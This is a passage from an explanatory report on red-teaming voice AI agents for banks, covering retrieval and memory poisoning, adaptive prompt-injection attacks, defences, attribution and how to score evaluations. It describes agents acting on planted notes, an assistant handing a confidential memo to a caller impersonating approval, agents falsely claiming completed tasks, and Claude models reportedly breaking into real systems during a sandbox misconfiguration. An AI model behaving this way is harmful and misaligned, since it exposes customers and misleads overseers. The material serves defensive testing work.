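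When an agent acted on planted text, the memory system could also save that action as a new memory. Under the optimised attack, 37% to 63% of the later tasks that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one memory created this way. Deleting the original note may therefore leave the attack in place.

All of these experiments used text, and the planted material was in documents or tool results rather than in a caller's speech. For Aegis, Li and colleagues did test spoken attempts to feed an agent false information, but they judged success from the same conversation, not a later one.

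### What speech changes

Speech recognition errors can alter the search before an attacker acts. In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, Bao (2026) used synthetic voices with four English accents to read questions that require several documents to answer. On one question set, the simplest retrieval system's score for matching the correct answer (out of 1) fell from 0.468 with typed questions to 0.331 with the Nigerian-accented voice. The most elaborate system's score fell from 0.645 to 0.450. On that set, 87% to 96% of the answers that went wrong involved a garbled name. Trying several transcripts, or replacing names with similar-sounding ones from the collection, recovered little of the loss.

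If speech recognition mishears a name, the retriever might miss a document planted for the correct name. But an attacker could also plant a document for a common mishearing, which few genuine passages would match. In the nearest evidence, Zhang and colleagues reworded each query before the search, which reduced CorruptRAG's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 91%. However, rewording usually keeps names intact, whereas speech recognition often changes them.

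The second difference is that a phone agent typically gives one short reply, while a website can show a link beside each claim. If four retrieved passages contain the bank's real phone number and one contains the attacker's, the caller hears only one number and doesn't learn that the passages disagreed. If the model chose the attacker's number, the caller can ask where it came from, but the same model will answer that question.

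No published experiment appears to have tested retrieval poisoning in a voice agent. A useful experiment would put the same questions to the same poisoned collection typed, spoken clearly, and spoken over a phone line with varied accents and noise. The tester would log the transcript, the query, the returned passages and the spoken answer. If speech changed the attack success rate, the tester could tell from these logs whether the change came from the retriever or the language model. Repeating the tests on a clean collection would give the benign completion rate.

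The same experiment could include pairs of calls. In the first call, a simulated attacker makes a false claim. The second call starts a new session with whatever the system saved. To test whether hearing an answer makes people more trusting, researchers would also need human participants, some hearing the false number and others reading it beside its source.

### Keeping planted text out

Limiting who can write to the collection is the most direct defence, since it can keep poisoned text out. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also lists controls on provenance (where each text came from) and on which documents a system may retrieve.

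A bank can limit what callers are able to change by talking to its voice agent. If the rule about one-time codes depends on a field that only staff can edit, a caller's false note has no effect. The bank could also have the agent save less from each call. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), saving and retrieving information freely makes agents better at long tasks but also gives attackers more openings.

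Notes that remain need a record of their source. *MemHarmBench* (2026) distinguishes a preference the user authorised, which may properly guide later behaviour, from a rule that arrived in outside content. If a program shortens both to "send statements to this address", nobody can tell them apart without a label showing the source.

Labeling outside documents as untrusted works very well with some models and badly with others. Pulipaka and colleagues added such labels and told the assistant not to form memories from the labeled documents. The share of false memories about preferences and beliefs that GPT-5.5 saved fell from 99.8% to 4.6%, and the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to zero. GPT-5.4 still saved 69.6%, and DeepSeek V4-Pro saved 78.8%. When the attacker adapted to the labels, GPT-5.4's rate rose to 84.0%.

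An optimised warning without labels looked better at first, but an adaptive attack raised Kimi K2.6's rate from 6.2% to 64.6%. Neither defence fits the one-time code example well, because the claim in that example comes from the caller rather than from a document.

Filters that look for suspicious text are weak against plausible falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to detect planted text. It caught 95% of texts containing commands but only 10% of texts planted by the CorruptRAG attack. In the CorruptRAG test, it also flagged 20% of clean text. *MemPoison* (2026) found that filters applied when an agent saves a memory are much less effective against attacks that go beyond plainly corrupted entries.

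Adding more correct passages to the model's input cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%. CorruptRAG's success rate fell only from 97% to 80%, probably because its text gives the model a reason to dismiss the correct passages as outdated.

### Tracing a wrong answer

When a customer reports that the agent gave a false number, the bank needs to find the text responsible. Cui and Liu's method requires a log of the exact passages the model read. The method removes one passage at a time and reruns the model to see whether the false answer disappears. It then repeats this with sentences and phrases inside the passage that mattered most. This lets the bank delete a planted phrase and keep the rest of a useful page.

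Cui and Liu measured the overlap between the text each method marked and the text the attacker had planted, where 1 is a perfect match. Averaged over four open models, their method scored 0.74 to 0.97, depending on the attack and question set. Two earlier methods, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, scored 0.19 to 0.81 after the researchers adapted them to mark short stretches of text.

The test suited the new method because the test counted only cases where the false answer matched text in a retrieved passage. Tracing would be harder if the planted text made the agent refuse a request or call a tool.

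Tracing also can't find anything the bank didn't log. A recording of the call would show that the agent gave the wrong number but not which passage it came from, and someone may have edited that passage since. If the source was a stored note, the bank would also have to find any later notes derived from it. It could do this more easily if every note listed the notes that the agent had read before writing it.

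### Checking against an authoritative record

The bank can avoid relying on retrieved passages for the facts that matter most. It could keep its fraud number in a record that only a few employees can change, and have ordinary code supply the number whenever a caller asks. In a cascaded system, code could also check every phone number in the model's reply before speech synthesis reads it out, and block any that isn't on the bank's list. This is harder in a speech-to-speech system, because the caller may hear the number before any software has checked it.

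This defence appears to be untested against planted documents. It suits phone numbers, fees and payment details, which the bank can list in advance. It can't settle open questions, such as whether the bank will refund a particular fraud. For those, the agent could text the caller a link to the page it used, as long as code takes the link from the search log and the page is on the bank's own site.

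## How to build and score an adversarial evaluation

A bank can find out whether its voice agent would pay an impostor by attacking the agent in a copy of its systems where no real money can move. Suppose the agent can look up customers, freeze cards, raise credit limits, make payments and send email. The bank could test it in this order:

1. List the agent's tools and everything worth protecting, including information that the agent can read aloud.
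2. Decide where each attacker stands and what that attacker knows and can touch. One might be a caller who has a customer's date of birth, another a supplier who can write one invoice and never hears the call.
3. Write each forbidden outcome as a condition that a program can check.
4. Build a separate backend, fill it with invented customers, and restore it to the same state before every call.
5. Run each scenario with and without the attack, keeping the customer's request, voice and background noise the same.
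6. Record the execution trace, the audio in both directions and the version of every component.
7. Grade the calls.
8. Repair whatever let each attack succeed, preferably in code outside the model.
9. Run everything again, including the benign calls, and add attacks that nobody looked at while making the repair.

Building the backend can take a lot of work. Chen and colleagues spent more than 16,000 expert hours and $120,000 in API credits on DTap, which imitates more than 50 services. A bank with one agent needs only one backend, and may already have a test copy of it.

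Matching the calls takes some care when the attack is a sound. If a bystander speaks an instruction in the attacked call, the benign call should contain a harmless remark of similar length and loudness. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether the agent failed the customer because of the instruction or the noise.

### Forbidden outcomes that a program can check

"Don't leak customer data" is too vague for a program to check. The bank has to specify which data, where it might appear and at what point in the call:

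| Forbidden outcome | Check |
|---|---|
| Reading out an address to an unverified caller | The address occurs in the agent's speech before the verification tool returns a match |
| Paying the wrong account | The payments table has a new row with a payee that the scenario doesn't allow |
| Emailing a statement to a stranger | The test mail server receives the statement for any address other than the one on file |
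| Saving a caller's false claim as a fact | A second call skips the one-time code |

Invented data helps because each fake customer can have a unique address. An exact text search can still miss a spoken address, since the agent may say "fourteen B" for "14B" and the transcript may contain errors.

*HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark of 128 attacks on agents, defines what counts as the legitimate result, the unauthorised effect and the absence of that effect in each case. Checking for the legitimate result is necessary because an agent that crashes also avoids doing harm.

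A badly built scenario can produce the wrong result whatever the agent does. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) rejects cases in which the attack can't reach the agent, such as an instruction planted in a file that the agent has no reason to open, because the agent would appear to resist an attack it never encountered. *AutoRedClaw* also rejects cases in which the attacker's goal is already true at the start. If the attacker wants a card cancelled and the card is already cancelled, every call counts as a successful attack. A third fault is a check that never fires. Testers can catch this by having a script carry out the forbidden action directly and seeing whether the check flags it.

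### Scripts, adaptive callers, people and optimised audio

| Source of attacks | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | Confirming after each update that old attacks still fail | Can't respond to a refusal, and go out of date |
| Language-model caller | Holding many varied conversations cheaply | May drift from its goal or decline to attack |
| Human testers | Finding approaches that nobody has scripted | Slow, expensive and uneven in skill |
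| Optimised audio | Testing altered recordings like AudioHijack's | Needs the weights of the target model or a close relative |

A script's value depends partly on which model it has beaten. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyse the competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A library of scripts collected from weak models will therefore make a strong agent look safer than it is.

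A language-model caller can adapt during a conversation, as the attacker in Aegis did. It should also learn between calls, which the callers in VAmoS Bench could not do. Human callers remain useful because they find approaches the software misses, and testers can turn each successful attempt into a reusable script.

### Why the attacker should know the defence

A low attack success rate may mean only that the attacker used old methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose an automated attack to suit each defence. These attacks proposed inputs, scored the results and revised the best ones. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

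Two of the defences changed the prompt. One marked which text the model should trust, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. A contest with more than 500 participants also produced 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

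CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, found a similar gap without any added defence. Against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack written for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The testers developed the new attack on some of AgentDojo's tasks and measured it on others, so they hadn't just fitted it to the test. A company should split its scenarios the same way when it repairs an agent, or it may only measure how well the agent handles the scenarios used for the repair.

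A caller can't try thousands of variations on a bank that locks the account after three failures. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, so their 90% result doesn't predict what such a bank would see. But an attacker may be able to rehearse on another agent built with the same commercial platform and then call the bank once. The tester should report how much the attacker knew and how many attempts it had, including rehearsals.

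More recent work supports this. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that, on a small Qwen model, defences that let through few fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user received it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is better at protecting a secret the code can recognise, such as a customer's address, than at stopping a payment that looks like any other.

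### What automated services find

Companies can also buy or download software that generates attacks, delivers them and reports what worked. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such services on ten open-source agent applications, including a banking assistant, a shop and an email agent. Each service tried 46 scenarios three times. Direct attacks had up to ten turns, and indirect attacks had one chance to plant text.

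| Service | Verified successes in 138 runs | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 (25.4%) | 15 |
| Dreadnode | 35 (25.4%) | 15 |
| Promptfoo | 35 (25.4%) | 14 |
| DeepTeam | 29 (21.0%) | 12 |

The gap between DeepTeam and the others could easily be chance. The four services together succeeded in 18 scenarios, only three more than PyRIT or Dreadnode alone, so running all four added little. Most of the applications ran on GPT-4.1 mini and the other two on Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are small models, and the services might do worse against stronger ones.

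The services use different criteria for success, and each has access to only part of what happens. A service may count a reply as a success because it sounds compliant, even if the application did nothing, or miss an effect that never shows up in the reply. Zhou and colleagues therefore ignored the services' verdicts and scored each scenario with a separate program that checked outgoing messages, payments and other records. They don't report how often the services' verdicts were wrong.

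Even the verified successes include partial disclosures. In one scenario, every successful run revealed just one of four credentials. PyRIT earned full credit in 29 of its 35 successes, Dreadnode in 27 and Promptfoo in 25.

No service succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios for the banking assistant, the smart home and a tool for managing servers, but this isn't good evidence that those applications are secure. In one banking run, Promptfoo planted a note in an invoice, and the assistant chose the attacker as payee and asked the user to confirm. The run ended there because the test sent no more user messages. Zhou and colleagues point out that Promptfoo had information about the confirmation step but didn't account for it. A real customer might well have said yes, so a phone test should include a customer who does.

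Another case study shows that three failed attacks are weak evidence that an agent is secure. Promptfoo had failed at the same scenario in all three runs of the main evaluation. In the case study, an enterprise assistant refused to fetch a confidential memo for an ordinary employee and asked for authorisation. Promptfoo, posing as the employee, claimed that a project lead had approved the request. The assistant accepted this claim, got the memo's contents from a second agent and posted them to the group.

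The services averaged 68 to 133 seconds per run, and PyRIT's recorded use of language models would cost about half a cent to two cents per run. At that price, a company can afford many more than three runs per scenario.

### From typed text to a real room

Text tests can't show what happens when an agent mishears, and each more realistic method costs more:

| Method | What it adds | What it still leaves out | Cost |
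|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | The model, tools and backend | Hearing, timing and interruptions | Cents per run |
| Synthetic audio sent as a file or stream | Accents, noise, overlapping voices and misheard words | The phone network, microphone and room | Low, and easy to run in parallel |
| Live telephone calls | Phone compression, lost audio and real delays | The room, if software plays speech straight into the line | Call charges, and every call takes its full length |
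| Loudspeaker and microphone | Distance, direction, echo and real devices | Conditions in other rooms | Equipment, space and staff time |

The extra realism can make an attack more or less effective. AudioAgentSecurity's loudspeaker attacks became much weaker when the loudspeaker pointed sideways, while phone audio made the voice-triggered backdoor work in some copies of the model and fail in others.

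Testers can try many attacks in text and repeat the promising ones by phone. They should also repeat a random sample of the attacks that failed in text, because an agent may reject a written claim but accept the same claim after mishearing it. Attacks that depend on sound, such as a second voice in the room, have to be tested in audio from the start.

### What counts as a success

An agent's words, its tool calls and the database can all disagree. These examples assume an attacker who is after a higher credit limit or a customer's address:

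| The agent says | Tool call | Database | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've raised your limit" | None | Unchanged | The attack failed, and the agent made a false claim |
| "I can't do that" | Raises the limit | Limit raised | The attack succeeded |
| "I can't do that" | Tries to raise the limit | Unchanged, because the backend refused | The attack failed, but only the backend stopped it |
| The customer's address | Looks up the customer | Unchanged | The attack succeeded |

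A tester who checks only the transcript, the tool calls or the tool results will misjudge some cases, so VAmoS Bench graded all three together. Liu, Guo and colleagues note in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that an agent can give a correct and harmless final answer after opening something it had no permission to open. The order of events also matters, because an address that is fine to read out after verification would be leaked if the agent read it out earlier.

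Blocked attempts should be counted separately from successful attacks. If the model attempts forbidden payments on 10% of calls and the backend refuses them all, the attack success rate is zero, but only while the backend's check remains in place.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), the testing tool PyRIT scores what an agent says but doesn't natively observe its tool calls. A company using PyRIT has to add its own logging. Test calls that never connect, or whose logs are lost, belong in a separate category because they don't show that the agent resisted an attack.

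### When a language model is the judge

Code can't settle some questions, such as whether an agent hinted that a name was correct. Testers often have a language model judge these, but language models make mistakes, and so do simpler programs that search for telltale phrases. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a tool that reported many successful attacks, but most were refusals that quoted the attacker's phrase.

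False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Let $\pi$ be the true attack success rate, $\eta$ the share of successful attacks that the judge catches, and $\phi$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly calls successes. The share of reported successes that are real is

$$\frac{\pi\eta}{\pi\eta + (1-\pi)\phi}.$$

According to *Agentic Security*, typical phrase-matching programs catch roughly 90% of successful attacks ($\eta = 0.9$) and wrongly count roughly 30% of failed attacks as successes ($\phi = 0.3$). If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, such a program would catch 45 of them and add 285 false alarms. The measured success rate would be 33% instead of 5%, and only about one in seven reported successes would be real.

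An agent's confident tone can mislead a language model that is judging it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service conversations, held in text and without any attack. In 616 of them, the agent claimed to have completed something that it hadn't. Advani asked five models to tell these false claims from real completions. Even with the full task description, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same mistake could have inflated the attack success rates in Aegis, where the judge saw only transcripts.

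In *SynChain* (2026), a judge that read execution logs and the files agents produced did much better, agreeing with human graders on 96 of 100 runs. Advani's judges also saw tool results in most conditions, so access to evidence can't fully explain the difference. The *SynChain* judge probably had an easier task, because a particular harmful action leaves a visible trace, while a judge of ordinary service has to notice what is missing.

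All four of the judge's errors in *SynChain* were false alarms. *SynChain* reports a significance test that found no systematic bias, but the test couldn't have detected any with only four disagreements. Four false alarms in at most 100 failed attacks is a false-alarm rate of at least 4%. If an agent's true attack success rate were 1%, a 4% false-alarm rate would raise the measured rate to about 5%.

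It is better to use a language model only where code can't decide. *ACEA* (2026) lists the evidence of success in advance. Any match counts as a success, the log records what matched, and a language model scores the rest. *ACEA* also reports leaks outside the stated goal separately, so they don't inflate the success rate. A person should then review every reported success and a random sample of the reported failures. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

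### How many calls are enough

An agent that resists every attack in a small test may still be fairly easy to break. If the true success rate is $p$ and the calls are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ calls is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 32 calls, the number graded in VAmoS Bench's prompt injection test, the bound is 8.9%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 calls without a success, which would occupy one phone line for about 25 hours at five minutes per call.

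Even a 1% success rate per call is high if attackers can keep calling, because it gives them about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent calls. To show with the same confidence that attackers have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in 100 calls, the bank would need about 5,800 test calls with no successes. Few companies will run that many for each forbidden outcome. This is a good reason to put a hard limit in the backend, where engineers can inspect the rule itself rather than infer its reliability from test calls.

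Real calls are rarely independent. Suppose the 32 calls consist of eight scripts played four times each. If the agent always responds the same way to a given script, the test has only eight independent results, and the upper bound is 31%. NIST's AI 800-3 recommends statistical models that separate differences between test items from chance variation between repeats. The agency demonstrated them on question-and-answer benchmarks, not attacks.

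Dependence between calls also affects repeated attempts. When CAISI tried five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have reached almost 100% if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, so some tasks evidently kept failing. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than the formula predicts, so testers should measure success over repeated attempts as well as calculate it.

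### Rates to report together

A repair can improve the attack success rate by making the agent useless. In this invented example, the bank adds a stern warning to the agent's prompt:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 14 of 200 (7%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Benign completion rate | 240 of 300 (80%) | 186 of 300 (62%) |
| False refusal rate | 9 of 300 (3%) | 66 of 300 (22%) |

The *false refusal rate* is the share of legitimate requests that the agent refuses. It shows that benign completion fell because the agent refused more of these requests, not because it misheard more customers or chose the wrong tools. The attack success rate alone would have suggested a clear improvement, just as it made the weakest models in AudioAgentSecurity look better than they were.

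Small changes on a retest may also be luck. If successes had fallen from 14 in 200 to 6 in 200, chance could still explain the drop.

The report should give each forbidden outcome its own row, because an average hides differences in severity. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Their average success rate of 57% is a poor measure of the risk, because the rates and the damage both differed widely between tasks. For the bank's agent, one payment to an impostor may matter more than 50 callers who get it to tell jokes. Each row should show the number of calls, successes and blocked attempts, and the likely damage.

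### Consent, disclosure and isolation

The bank should get permission from everyone whose systems or voices the test uses, including its phone provider, the agent's supplier, the human testers and anyone whose voice it clones. If the agent can transfer calls, it should transfer test calls to a test number, so that staff who never agreed to take part don't have to deal with a fake emergency. Attacking another company's live agent without permission may be illegal, and a successful attack could expose real customers.

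Some experiments, such as tests of whether people notice a hidden voice, depend on surprise. Participants can consent beforehand to a possible attack without knowing when it might happen, and the researchers can explain everything afterwards. Ultrasonic and loudspeaker tests belong in a closed room, away from other people's phones and voice assistants.

The test system should have no route to live services. Its credentials should work only on the fake backend, its email should go to a test mail server, and its network should block every outside connection except those it needs, such as the model supplier's. Testers should try to get past the block before each round. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that a misconfiguration during cybersecurity tests that year left Claude models connected to the internet, although they had been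 told in their prompts that they were not, and that the models broke into real companies' systems.

When a test finds a flaw in a supplier's product, the tester should tell the supplier privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. The published account can give the cause, the conditions and the success rate without including a working attack.

### What current guidance asks for

No NIST document appears to require a particular adversarial test for voice agents. NIST AI 800-2, the agency's draft on automated benchmark evaluations, is voluntary. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. In January, CAISI (2026) also asked the public how to measure and improve the security of AI agents.

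AI 200-2, a newer draft that NIST (2026) released for comment in August, comes closer to what a bank needs. It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations, though they still have to choose the tests. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) notes that the draft can cover agents. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing and evaluations of agents.

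The security non-profit OWASP publishes a list of ten major risks for applications built on language models, which Darapaneni and colleagues turn into a table of controls. The list can help a tester think of forbidden outcomes, but it doesn't cover how many calls to run or what success rate is acceptable. A bank has to set those numbers itself, and should set them before the first call, because once results are in, it is easy to choose a pass mark that the agent has already met.
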